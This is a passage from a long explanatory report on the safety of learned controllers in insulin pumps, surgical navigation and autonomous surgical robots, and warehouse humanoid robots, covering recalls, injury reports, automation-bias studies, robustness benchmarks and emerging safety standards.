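In the insulin study, the researchers deliberately undertrained the network at first. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the next 9,600. They then tested the network without its guard from 1,000 starting states. The original network reached an unrecoverable state every time, and the retrained network never did. The paper reports 61 updates to the network, which is hard to reconcile with 250 runs that led to retraining.

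The simulated patient was much easier to control than a real body. The simulation included no meals, and the controller knew exactly how much insulin was under the skin, which a glucose sensor cannot measure. The same equations simulated the patient and produced the monitor's forecasts. If a real person were more sensitive to insulin than the simulated patient, the monitor would approve doses that are too large. Phan and colleagues leave such differences to future work.

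Because retraining turns the network into an adaptive model, the safety argument has to depend on the guard. A more cautious approach is to adapt only a few settings. In a trial that Stanford Health Care described, phone software updated the dosing settings of 35 adults every week for 13 weeks. Time in range was 69 percent, compared with 66 percent on a pump without full automation. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the weekly updates.

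### When stopping causes the injury

An insulin pump can't safely stay stopped until someone arrives, as a rover can, because a person with type 1 diabetes cannot go without insulin for long. In November 2026 the FDA announced a recall of certain Tandem Mobi pumps that falsely detect blockages, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026). The pump then suspends insulin and sounds an alarm, and insulin stays off until the user acknowledges the alarm and restarts delivery. By 28 October, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths. The FDA put the recall in its most serious class.

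Suspending delivery does little harm when a tube is blocked, because hardly any insulin is getting through, but after a false detection the suspension itself cuts off the insulin. A better dosing network could not have prevented these injuries, since the pump was not delivering the doses. The report does not include the number of pumps in use, so the count does not show how often the fault injures people.

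Equipment problems also caused the most common adverse event, high glucose, in a trial of the "bionic pancreas", another automated system, according to Children's National's *Trial shows bionic pancreas improves type 1 diabetes management*. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* reports that the only severe low-glucose event in its trial's closed-loop period occurred while the algorithm was not running. These results don't show that a neural controller is safe, because learned controllers have been used far less than pumps and sensors and have had far fewer chances to fail.

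### What a sleeping wearer can oversee

In eight hours of sleep, a system with a five-minute cycle makes 96 dosing decisions that the wearer does not see. A sleeping person may not notice the sweating or shaking that can warn of low glucose, and can't check a suspicious reading with a finger prick. They can intervene only if an alarm is loud enough to wake them. In the drifting-sensor example, the low-glucose alarm does not sound because it relies on the same reading. A high-glucose alarm might go off instead, and a drowsy wearer who trusts it could order more insulin.

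The Tandem recall shows the opposite problem. The system detects something and sounds an alarm, but insulin doesn't restart until a person responds. Someone who sleeps through the alarm could go without insulin until morning.

Wearers can also take precautions before bed, such as checking the tube and the insulin supply or having the alarms sent to a partner's phone. Trial participants often have more help. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Safety and Feasibility Testing of a Smaller Network Version of AIDANET (MiniNET)* specifies remote monitoring during the week at home, so the good results were obtained under oversight that ordinary users may not have.

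People may oversee doses poorly even when they are awake. In a trial of ABC4D, an adaptive calculator for meal doses, participants accepted 79 percent of its recommendations and 94 percent of a standard calculator's, and the adaptive version did not improve their glucose. In another trial, hospital doctors accepted 98.9 percent of an AI system's doses, with results similar to those of senior specialists. This high rate could reflect good advice or automation bias. Researchers could tell which by including some wrong doses, under supervision, and counting how many the doctors catch.

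## Surgical navigation and robots that operate

A surgeon using a navigation system is awake, highly trained and looking at its output, so human oversight should work far better in an operating room than for a sleeping insulin-pump wearer. But surgeons rely on these systems most where they can't see well, which makes a wrong output hard to notice. Some research robots also move the instruments on their own while a surgeon watches.

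### Finding an instrument inside the head

In sinus surgery, the surgeon works through the nostrils, close to the eyes, the brain and the carotid arteries, which carry blood to the brain. A navigation system tracks the tip of an instrument and shows its position on a CT scan taken before the operation.

The system first has to align the scan with the patient's head, a step called registration. Typically the surgeon touches or traces points on the face, and software finds the shift and rotation that best fit those points to the scan. If the fit is rotated by a small angle θ, a point at distance d from the centre of rotation appears in the wrong place by about:

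error = d × tan θ

An error of 2 degrees displaces a point 80 millimetres away by 2.8 millimetres, which can matter next to an artery. The surgeon can check the alignment by touching a structure visible through the camera and seeing whether the marker lands on it, but a good match near the nostril doesn't guarantee one further in.

Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to its TruDi Navigation System in 2021, about three years after the system went on the market. The new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses, according to Reuters' February 2026 investigation, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*.

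### A hundred reports

Before the change, the FDA had received reports of seven TruDi malfunctions and one patient injury. Since then it has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to these reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injury reports allege that TruDi gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. In one report, fluid from around the brain leaked from a patient's nose, and in another, the surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull.

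Two patients had strokes, one in 2022 and one in 2023, after alleged damage to a carotid artery, and both sued in Texas. One plaintiff argues that TruDi was "arguably safer" before the software changes and alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80 percent accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between TruDi or its AI and any alleged injury. Reuters could not verify the patients' claims.

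### Why the reports cannot establish the cause

Reports rose from fewer than three a year (eight in three years) to about 25 a year (100 in about four years), roughly a ninefold increase. If surgeons also used TruDi nine times as often, the risk per operation did not change. The investigation does not include the number of operations, so nobody can calculate that risk from it.

The FDA warns that such reports often lack detail, that it sometimes receives several about one incident, and that they cannot by themselves show who or what was to blame. Lawsuits and news coverage can also prompt people to report events they otherwise wouldn't have. Reports can be wrong, too. Medtronic reviewed 16 reports that its implanted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses, and concluded that the device had missed only one.

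Even if the risk did rise, the learned feature may not be the cause. Acclarent says the feature labels anatomy and plans paths, while the instrument's location on the screen depends on tracking and registration. A software update could still disturb the tracking, for instance through a bug in shared code. The two stroke cases also had the same surgeon as well as the same device, and the surgeon was a paid consultant to Acclarent at the time.

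Records from the devices would be the most direct evidence. If TruDi stored the scan, the registration points and the tracked positions, engineers could replay an operation through the versions of the software from before and after the update. If both versions showed the instrument in the same wrong place, the update did not cause the error. A scan taken after the injury would show where the instrument had been.

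To find out whether the overall risk rose, researchers would need to know how many operations were done with each software version and whether the surgeon used the feature. If the rate of serious injury doubled from 1 in 1,000 operations to 2 in 1,000, they would need about 23,500 operations with each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. Only a registry covering many hospitals could supply that many.

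### A robot that clips and cuts

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that performed one stage of gallbladder removal with no surgeon at the controls. The robot was a research version of the da Vinci, a common surgical robot that a surgeon normally steers from a console. It had to place three clips on the duct that drains the gallbladder and three on the artery that supplies it, then cut both. This takes 17 steps, including the movements in between.

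The robot in *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* uses two neural networks. One, the planner, takes the five latest camera images every three seconds and writes an instruction in plain English, such as to place the second clip on the left tube. If it detects an error, it writes a correction instead, such as to move the right gripper away. The other network turns the instruction and the images into about two seconds of motion.

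Both networks learned by imitating people. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders, all outside the body. In about 5,000 of them, the operator deliberately started from a bad position, such as after a missed grasp, and showed how to recover.

The robot then completed all 17 steps on each of eight gallbladders it had not seen before. The team's project page, *SRT-H* (2025), shows mistakes it made along the way, with the clip applier reaching for both tubes at once or overshooting its target, and the gripper missing the gallbladder. The planner corrected each one. In a preliminary comparison, the robot moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon but took about 41 percent longer.

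The planner chose the right next step 97 percent of the time and correctly judged whether to issue a correction 95 percent of the time. When it had to choose among 18 kinds of correction, it was right 70 percent of the time. At one decision every three seconds, a 5 percent error rate means about one wrong judgement a minute. The robot could still finish because many such errors, such as a missed grasp, do no harm before the next decision, but a later decision could not undo a cut through the wrong tube.

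Eight successes are also a small sample. A robot that failed in 31 percent of operations would still have about a 5 percent chance of completing eight in a row. Each step of a long procedure must be very reliable, since a robot that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes all 17 steps only 84 percent of the time.

Robots like this usually depend on a workstation in the same room rather than a chip inside the arm. In *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025) ran other learned controllers for the same type of robot on a workstation with two powerful graphics cards.

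The planner's instructions make the robot easier to follow than most neural networks, and a person can override them with spoken commands. But an instruction to clip the left tube shows only what the robot is about to do, not whether the network has identified the tube correctly.

### What changes in a living patient

A living patient bleeds and breathes, so tissue moves and blood can block the camera's view. To test part of this, the team added blood-like dye and changed the robot's starting position, and the robot still succeeded, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder*. Dye changes the colour of the tissue but, unlike blood from a cut artery, doesn't keep flowing. Axel Krieger, one of the researchers, calls the work a proof of concept.

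The training setup also left out some of the hardest parts of the operation. Hansen and colleagues explain that people first dissected the tissue until both tubes were clearly visible. A third robot arm then held the tissue still, and a clamp kept bile from leaking. In a patient, the surgeon identifies each tube during this dissection, and mistaking the main bile duct for the gallbladder's own duct is one of the most serious errors in this operation.

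The researchers also excluded about 10 percent of the specimens because of unusual anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct. Surgeons can't exclude patients for this reason. The robot's instructions refer to a left and a right tube, and the left one is "typically" the duct, but it may not be where the tubes cross.

SRT-H also used small cameras mounted on the instruments, in addition to the main one. The laboratory frame left plenty of room for them, but in a patient they would have to fit through small incisions. Zbinden and colleagues cite a version without these extra cameras that succeeded in seven of nine attempts at individual clipping and cutting tasks. The sample is tiny, but the two failures suggest the extra views may matter.

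### Appendix removal in live rabbits

Yee, Oh and colleagues in Seoul have since tested a learned system on live rabbits (*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, 2026). They attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 usable demonstrations on four rabbits. They trained a network on these and let it control two robot arms in four other rabbits. The robot had to grasp and lift the appendix, then cut it with electric current (electrosurgery).

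The network completed the operation in three of the four rabbits, in 15 to 34 seconds each. In the fourth, before the network could act, a conventional guard stopped an arm that was too close to its joint limits, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation. The network succeeded each time it took control, but three cases are too few to rule out a true failure rate as high as 63 percent.

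The surgeon had to press a key to tell the network which of four phases the operation was in. A second model was meant to identify the phase from the video, but its output matched the surgeon's choice only 24.6 percent of the time, about the same as guessing at random. Yee and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift, because the camera used in the operations differed from the one in the training videos. The whole system ran on one workstation with a single graphics card and typically took 24 milliseconds per decision, within a limit of 200.

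Before the animal tests, the researchers compared 31 designs in a simulator. In one comparison, they varied how many layers of a pretrained vision network the training could adjust, with 16 simulated operations for each version:

| Adjustable layers | Average error on recorded demonstrations | Runs with a dangerous deviation at the incision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.152 | 6% |
| 1 | 0.148 | 19% |
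| 2 | 0.146 | 19% |
| 3 | 0.143 | 56% |
| 4 | 0.142 | 69% |

Versions that matched the surgeon's recorded movements more closely endangered the simulated patient more often. Small errors can add up once the robot acts on its own outputs, and a test on recordings doesn't show this. The safest version never closed its jaws on the tissue, so the team chose the version with one adjustable layer.

In the live animals, the controller limited the instruments to 50 millimetres per second and was set to abort if a shaft moved more than 5 millimetres from its pivot point at the incision. The largest deviation under the network's control was 0.84 millimetres. The current could switch on only if the network's signal for it was strong enough twice in a row, with the cutting jaw closed, the system armed and an operator's interlock released. These safety checks cannot confirm that the tissue between the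 jaws is the appendix.

### Headsets that show hidden bone

Some spine surgeons wear a headset that displays an image of the patient's vertebrae over the skin, so they can aim a screw without turning to a monitor. Software outlines the bones in a CT scan, increasingly with a learned model. The remaining steps are mostly geometry. Registration aligns the scan with the patient, cameras track markers on the patient and the instruments, and the headset draws a separate image for each eye.

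If the errors of these parts are independent, they combine roughly as the square root of the sum of their squares. With invented errors of 1 millimetre for the outline, 1 for tracking and 2 for registration:

√(1² + 1² + 2²) ≈ 2.4 millimetres

Halving the outline error would reduce the total error only to about 2.3, so a better learned model may barely improve accuracy. The formula does not apply to gross mistakes, such as labelling the wrong vertebra.

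In a 2021 study, Camilo Molina and colleagues measured the accuracy of one headset, xvision. They placed 113 screws and needles in five cadavers and compared the positions the system showed with the real ones. The average difference was about 2 millimetres and 2.4 degrees. A screw 6 millimetres thick in a channel of bone 8 millimetres wide has only 1 millimetre to spare on each side. But many vertebrae have more room, and a deviation along the length of the screw often does less harm than one to the side.

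The surgeon can check the overlay by comparing it with the skin or exposed bone, and by touching a landmark with a tracked pointer. But the surgeon can't see the inner wall of the bone, which the screw must not break through. An X-ray during the operation can check the screw's position, but by then the screw may already be in the wrong place.

Similar overlays exist without a headset. *FDA clears Smith+Nephew's AI-powered arthroscopy platform* (Eydis, 2026) describes a system for joint surgery that uses cloud-based AI to build a 3D model of the patient's anatomy from MRI or CT scans, then lays it over the live video. Because the AI works from scans taken before the operation, a surgeon can in principle check the 3D model without time pressure, but can check its alignment with the moving joint only during surgery.

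### Levels of surgical autonomy

Researchers often grade surgical robots on a scale from 0 to 5, by analogy with self-driving cars, as *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Gastric Cancer Surgery* explains. A widely used version, proposed by Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues in 2017, looks roughly like this:

| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Follows the surgeon's movements | Controls everything |
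| 1 | Guides or steadies an instrument | Keeps continuous control |
| 2 | Carries out a task by itself | Starts and supervises the task |
| 3 | Proposes a plan and carries it out | Selects or approves the plan |
| 4 | Makes medical decisions | Supervises |
| 5 | Performs the whole operation | Nothing |

*Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* reports that most commercial systems are still at level 0. In July 2026, *US research team uses Unitree G1 humanoid robot to perform surgery* (Li, 2026) reported gallbladder removals on two live pigs, but these robots were also at level 0 because people controlled them remotely. The Seoul robot fits level 2, since the surgeon chose each phase. SRT-H is harder to place because it chose its own next step, but only within a fixed sequence on tissue that people had prepared.

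The levels describe how the robot and the surgeon share the work, not how dangerous an error would be. TruDi doesn't move anything, so it would be at the bottom of the scale, yet the alleged injuries include two strokes. A level 2 robot that holds a camera could be much safer than a level 0 system that shows an artery in the wrong place.

### Does a surgeon in charge make the system safe?

*Toward Autonomous Clinics* notes that surgeons keep the main authority over planning, decisions during the operation and emergency takeover. This protects the patient from a system error only if the surgeon notices it, trusts their own judgement over the system's and has time to act.

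The TruDi lawsuits raise doubts about the first of these conditions. In one case, according to a court filing, the patient's lawyer cited the surgeon's records as evidence that the surgeon did not realise how close he was to the carotid artery. Reuters could not see the records. If the account is right, the surgeon had full control of the instrument and lacked only the information that would have made him stop.

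Experiments on automation bias suggest that even experts defer to a wrong output when they can see the evidence for themselves. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers made 12 of 40 suggestions wrong on purpose:

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
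|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| High | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. In a 2024 study by Emely Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. Wrong advice had a much smaller effect there, overturning about 7 percent of initially correct estimates. The two studies measure different things, but the contrast fits the idea that people resist bad advice better if they have already formed their own view. Neither study tested surgeons during an operation, where the stakes are higher and looking again takes time.

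Time is the tightest limit when the robot moves by itself. If a surgeon takes one second to recognise an error and react, an instrument moving at the Seoul robot's speed limit of 50 millimetres per second travels 5 centimetres in that time, or 1 centimetre at a fifth of that speed. Someone who has watched a robot work well for an hour may need longer than a second. In a driving-simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to take back control of an automated car when there was no emergency. A surgeon watching a screen is probably more alert than those drivers but has much less room for error.

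Surgeons contribute more when they supply information the model lacks. In the Seoul simulator, the robot reached the last stage safely in 81 percent of runs when it was given the correct phase, and in 25 percent when it relied on the model trained to recognise phases from the demonstration videos. A surgeon who presses a key at each phase tells the robot the phase before it acts, so the surgeon's reaction time matters less.

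The same approach could work for the most dangerous steps. Only two of SRT-H's 17 steps are cuts, and the robot already pauses for people to change its tools. It could also wait before each cut until the surgeon has marked the tube to cut without seeing the robot's choice. If the surgeon's mark and the robot's choice differed, the robot would stay still and the surgeon would have time to look again.

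## Humanoid robots working near people

A humanoid robot on two legs has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright, whereas a surgical robot can hold still while the surgeon takes another look. Makers of humanoid robots also want them to do many different jobs, so they increasingly control them with models that turn camera images and spoken instructions into movement.

### From an instruction to a movement

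Engineers call such a model a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text, which already links the word "box" with pictures of boxes. They then train it on recordings of people operating robots by remote control. Each recording pairs camera images and an instruction with the movements the operator made. In use, the model receives new images, an instruction and the robot's joint positions, and outputs a short series of movement commands called an action chunk.

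Google DeepMind's first Gemini Robotics model, from March 2025, ran mostly in the cloud. About a quarter of a second passed between a camera image and the resulting commands. The robot needed 50 commands a second, so the model had to send them in chunks of at least about 13 (0.25 × 50) to cover the delay. During that delay, a robot hand moving at half a metre per second travels more than 12 centimetres, guided by an image that may be out of date.

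Gemini Robotics On-Device followed in June 2025. It runs on a computer in the robot and works without a network. Google trained it for a two-armed research robot and adapted it to others, including Apollo, a humanoid made by the American company Apptronik. Google reported that 50 to 100 demonstrations were enough to teach it a new task. Customers can therefore adapt the model with little data, but they can also quickly produce versions that nobody else has tested. In Gemini Robotics 1.5, released in September 2025, a separate reasoning model divides a long job into steps and a VLA carries them out.

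### The slow part and the fast part

A large model takes too long to compute each answer to keep a robot balanced. If a foot lands on the edge of a pallet, the legs have to respond within hundredths of a second. Developers therefore split the work between networks of different sizes. The American company Figure AI has published unusually specific figures for Helix, the software on its humanoids. The sizes of the two slower networks come from the first version, of February 2025, and the fastest network arrived with Helix 02 in January 2026:

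| Network | Updates per second | Parameters | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 2 | 7 to 9 | 7 billion | Interprets the scene and the instruction |
| System 1 | 200 | 80 million | Turns this into target positions for the joints |
| System 0 | 1,000 | 10 million | Keeps balance while following the targets |

Agility Robotics, which makes the warehouse humanoid Digit, also uses a separate network with fewer than a million parameters for whole-body control. NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* reports that Agility trained the network in simulation.

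If the fast part fails, the robot falls or thrashes. A monitor can detect this from tilt and joint speed, much as the Pisa pendulum's monitor used four numbers. If the slow part fails, the robot may keep its balance while swinging a box into someone's path. This is much harder to detect because the monitor has to locate the person.

### High scores that depend on the camera position

Researchers often compare VLAs on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects, for example putting a bowl on a plate. The best models complete more than 95 percent of them. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), Senyu Fei and colleagues kept the tasks but changed the conditions, including the camera's viewpoint, the lighting and the arm's starting position. These are the success rates for four of the models:

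| Model | Standard tasks | New camera viewpoint | New lighting | New starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 77% | 1% | 8% | 4% |
| UniVLA | 95% | 2% | 69% | 46% |
| π0 | 94% | 14% | 85% | 6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97% | 56% | 89% | 32% |

The three models that do well on the standard tasks differ by only three percentage points there, but by 54 points when the camera moves. The standard score is therefore a poor guide to which model would keep working after its camera was knocked. Changes in lighting affected the newer models much less than they affected OpenVLA, the oldest of the four.

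More varied training helps a model cope with some changes in conditions. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional demonstrations recorded under changed conditions. Its success rate rose to 93 percent with new camera viewpoints but stayed at about 30 percent with new starting positions.

A second 2025 study, *LIBERO-PRO* by Xueyang Zhou and colleagues, suggests why the standard scores are so high. Models that had scored above 90 percent fell to zero on some altered versions of the tasks. When the researchers replaced the target object with an unrelated one, the arm still made the grasping movement, and garbled instructions didn't change its movements either. The models had apparently memorised movements for familiar scenes, which works well when the test scenes closely resemble those used in training.

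Both studies used a single simulated arm, and neither tested Gemini Robotics On-Device, so their percentages do not carry over to a humanoid in a warehouse. But the conditions they varied will certainly vary there, because a humanoid's cameras move with its body and it stops in a slightly different place each time it walks up to a shelf. Real hardware has shown a similar weakness. In the Seoul rabbit operations of 2026, when the camera was different, the model that identified surgical phases did no better than guessing.

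Also, not every failed task is dangerous. An arm that misses an object wastes time, while one that repeats a memorised movement when a worker's hand is in the way can injure someone. LIBERO counts both as failures, so a safety engineer would need to record the type of failure as well as the rate.

### Declining a dangerous instruction

A robot that moves reliably can still do harm if it follows an instruction to put a metal bowl in a microwave or hand a knife to a toddler. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests whether a model recognises such dangers. Pierre Sermanet and colleagues introduced it in March 2025, in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. They generated many of the questions from hospital injury reports and images of real places, and compared the models' answers with human judgements about what a robot should do.

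The researchers also tried giving the models a "constitution", a written list of rules for the robot. The models agreed with the human judgements most often, 84.3 percent of the time, when they used rules that a model had generated from the data. Agreement was lower with rules written by people and with no rules.

A later version, ASIMOV-2.0, adds generated videos in which a safe scene turns dangerous, to test whether a model recognises when to intervene. It also tests limits that depend on the robot, such as how much it can lift. In both versions the models only answer questions about a scene, which does not show what a robot would physically do. A model might correctly answer that a hot drink should not go to a child, while the network that moves the hand still follows an instruction to give the child the drink.

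The *LIBERO-PRO* result matters in practice because a movement network that produces the same movement when an instruction is garbled cannot be relied on to respond to what makes an instruction dangerous. A separate component has to check instructions before they reach the network. For On-Device, Google recommended screening through its Live API, a cloud service, and passing the model's commands through conventional safety controllers. A robot without a connection would have only the safety controllers, unless its maker installed a local check.

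Such a check also misses instructions that become dangerous only while the robot is carrying them out. "Put the tote on the conveyor" is safe until somebody leans over the conveyor. Safety then depends on whether the robot detects the person and can stop without losing its balance.

### Why cutting the power makes things worse

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three kinds of stop. Category 0 cuts power to the motors immediately. Category 1 keeps the power on while the machine comes to a controlled stop, then cuts it. Category 2 brings the machine to a stop and leaves the power on. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, so it must end with the power off.

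On a warehouse vehicle, either kind leaves a heavy object standing still. A humanoid without power falls over. Agility's latest model, Digit 5, is 1.81 metres tall and weighs 129 kilograms, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). If it fell like a rigid, uniform pole of that height, its top would hit the floor at:

v = √(3gL) = √(3 × 9.81 × 1.81) ≈ 7.3 metres per second

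Here g is the acceleration due to gravity and L is the height. The speed is about 26 kilometres per hour. A fall from a 2-degree lean would take about 1.6 seconds, so a person who needs one second to react would have about 0.6 seconds to get clear. A real robot folds at the knees and hips and may fall more slowly or in a less predictable direction.

The third generation of Agility Robotics' humanoid robot Digit had only a remote emergency stop, according to the company's *Built for the Real World*. The engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot, but the robot fell whenever it lost contact with the controller, which created a new hazard. They later put a safety controller on board, using a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer. They also added a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot can stop without falling over, as heise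 online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains.

On a balancing robot, a category 1 stop works only while the sensors, motors and balance software are working. An onboard PLC can override a bad decision about where to walk. If the balance network fails, the PLC can cut the power, but the robot then falls. Either the balance controller needs its own safety evidence, or the robot needs a second, simpler controller that can lower it to the floor. The second option resembles the fallback on the Pisa rover, though that fallback only had to brake.

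### A robot that sits down

Agility unveiled Digit 5 on 15 September 2026. The robot uses sensors and learned models to detect people, then moves out of the way, stops or sits down depending on the situation. It also gives visible and audible signals before it moves, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as a person comes around a corner. This is sensible engineering because a robot close to the floor falls a much shorter distance when the power goes off.

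A humanoid robot that sits down when a person approaches has to start early enough to finish before the person reaches it. If detecting the person and sitting down take 2.5 seconds together, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, the limit in the Fraunhofer study, covers 4 metres in that time. If someone appears from behind a rack 2 metres away, the robot would have to do something quicker, such as standing still.

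Sensors on the building could warn the robot sooner. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, reports that Agility is working with the safety company FORT Robotics on systems that give the robot information beyond what its own sensors detect, and on a pendant that lets a person stop it. The immediate safety decisions stay on the robot. MoveTheNeedle.news cites Agility's co-founder Jonathan Hurst as saying that an independent safety system can intervene without a cloud connection. The person detection runs on NVIDIA's IGX Thor, the computer that has the separate safety island.

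Agility calls its goal "cooperative safety", meaning the robot shares a space with people at a safe distance and without barriers. The term does not mean that people can safely touch the robot while it works.

The published safety ratings are for earlier robots. In July 2025, Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reported that the safety PLC on the then-current Digit met performance level d. That rating applies to the safety functions the PLC provides, and a learned person detector would need its own rating. According to Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype*, a testing laboratory recognised by OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, inspected an earlier Digit at a customer's fulfilment site, and the robot passed checks that included mechanical, shock and interaction hazards.

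Agility does not appear to have announced a performance level or an independent assessment for Digit 5's person detection. Claims Journal's report on the launch mentions neither. The schedule has also slipped. In March 2026, Agility said it was on track to deliver the first cooperatively safe humanoid that year. By November, early customers were due to get Digit 5 in the first half of 2027, with general sales at the end of that year, and MoveTheNeedle.news still described cooperative safety as a development objective.

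Agility Robotics reports more than 65,000 hours of robot operation. Even with no dangerous failures, that record would be compatible with a rate of about one per 22,000 hours, roughly 46 times the limit for level d. The hours also provide almost no evidence about person detection because, according to the company, every humanoid it has deployed works behind physical barriers.

The barriers take up a lot of floor space. Claims Journal quotes Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, as saying that a warehouse can't put a 10-by-20 enclosure around each of 150 robots. If those dimensions are in feet, the enclosures would take up 30,000 square feet, or about 2,800 square metres.

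### Standards that leave out balance

A new edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, came out in 2025. Part 1 applies to the robot and Part 2 to the complete application, including the tools, the workspace and the people in it. The new edition states the functional-safety requirements for individual safety functions more explicitly and adds cybersecurity requirements. It also includes the rules for people and robots sharing a workspace, which used to be in a separate document. These rules include limits on the force and pressure with which a robot may touch different parts of the body.

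Engineers can apply much of this to a humanoid's arms. But the standard does not cover the risks of a robot that moves around, as BSI, the British standards body, pointed out in the case for a new standard. ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless trucks, excludes balancing robots, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not cover industrial sites. A maker can comply with every relevant clause of all three standards without having to address what should happen when the robot loses its balance.

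ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. It will cover industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", which ISO defines as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These include two-legged robots, four-legged robots and robots that balance on wheels. The standard applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't cover a humanoid in a shop or a home. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction a person controls entirely. A second part, on integrating the robots into a workplace, is to follow.

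In June 2026 the responsible committee was still reviewing a draft of the standard. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which points to completion in mid-2028. DIN, the German standards body, opened a project in March 2026 to adopt the result as a European and German standard. Agility proposed the standard and helps write it, so its position is much like NVIDIA's with the specification for AI in safety functions.

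A Chinese draft guideline of August 2026 calls for at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028, on subjects from testing methods to safety governance, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). A Chinese government programme launched in June aims for the capacity to deploy humanoids on the scale of 10,000 units by the end of 2026. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with cybersecurity or standards.

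### A lawsuit and two near misses

In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, formerly Figure AI's head of product safety, sued the company in a federal court in California. He alleges that he warned executives that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that Figure dismissed him in September 2025, days after his most direct safety complaints. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarises his claim that the robots' impact forces were more than twice those needed to cause a fracture. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a gash a quarter of an inch deep into a steel refrigerator door.

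Figure told CNBC that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, and called his allegations "falsehoods" that it would discredit in court. His complaint does not allege that a robot injured anyone. An independent laboratory could settle much of the technical question, regardless of why he was dismissed, by measuring the speed and impact force of the robot's arms and comparing them with the contact limits in ISO 10218.

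Yang and colleagues report that a Unitree H1, a Chinese humanoid, lost control during a test in July 2025 and damaged equipment. Video showed it hanging from a stand and thrashing its arms and legs with people close by. Its operator, Cix Liv, said the team had started a full-body control policy while the robot's feet were off the ground. If so, the fast part failed under distribution shift. A controller trained to balance on the floor gets no useful response from moving the legs in mid-air, and may keep making larger corrections. A simple rule that blocks the controller until foot sensors register the robot's weight would probably have prevented the failure.

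In a September 2025 essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, wrote that he had once been too close to a Digit robot when it fell. He advises people to stay at least 3 metres away from full-size walking robots. He gives little detail about the fall, so his account can't show how often robots fall or why. That distance is sensible for a machine as tall as Digit 5, which could hit anything within about 2 metres as it toppled.

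### Plans for a thousand robots

The logistics company GXO already uses Digit robots at a warehouse in Georgia, where they have moved more than 100,000 totes. In November 2026 it agreed with Apptronik to expand trials of Apollo. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the trials begin in 2027 and will test picking, packing and moving goods alongside GXO's staff. If the trials meet agreed performance and safety targets, the companies intend to deploy up to 1,000 robots over four years, starting in North America in late 2027. That is more than half a year before ISO 25785-1 is due, according to Novanta's timeline.

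At that scale, rare failures happen regularly. If 1,000 robots each work 5,000 hours a year, the fleet accumulates 5 million hours. Level d would allow up to five dangerous failures a year in any one safety function over those hours. Agility's record could not rule out a rate of one failure in 22,000 hours, even if it contained no failures, and at that rate the fleet would have about 230 a year. Many of these would injure nobody, because a failure only does harm if someone is within reach.

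The 2027 trials could narrow this range if GXO and Apptronik count how often a person comes near a robot and how often the robot responds too late, as well as how many totes it moves. The two companies will set the safety targets together, and both want the rollout to go ahead, so outsiders can judge the result only if the companies publish the targets and the counts.

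## European and American rules for learned safety functions

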